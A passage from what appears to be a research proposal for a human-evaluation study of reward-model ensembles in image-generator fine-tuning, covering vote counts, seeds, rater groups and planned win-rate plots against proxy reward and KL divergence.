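At six points in each run, people would compare images from the tuned model with images from the untuned one, without knowing which model made which. They would answer separate questions about overall preference, match to the prompt, realism and visible defects. The prompts should include ordinary requests as well as ones designed to expose known biases, such as requests for unattractive faces, muted colours or hands holding objects.

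Detecting a difference of five percentage points in win rate between two runs takes about 1,600 independent votes per run at each measurement point (for a 5% significance level and 80% power). With ten runs and six measurement points, that is 96,000 votes, about an eighth as many as the choices collected for HPSv2. Repeating every run with three random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance, and differences between seeds could raise the number of votes needed.

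Two separate groups of raters should also score the same images from each stage of training, to measure how strongly the reward models' errors correlate at that stage. Reward models that make different mistakes on ordinary images may make the same mistakes on images the generator produces during training.

The main results would be two plots of human win rate, one against the proxy's predicted win rate and one against KL divergence from the original generator. If an ensemble's peak human win rate is higher than its best member's, combining rewards has improved the images. If the peak is the same but takes more steps to reach, and the ensemble's curve against KL divergence matches the single reward's, combining rewards has only slowed training. If defects fall only in the run with ArtifactReward, developers would do better to look for problems their rewards can't detect than to add another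 general preference model.
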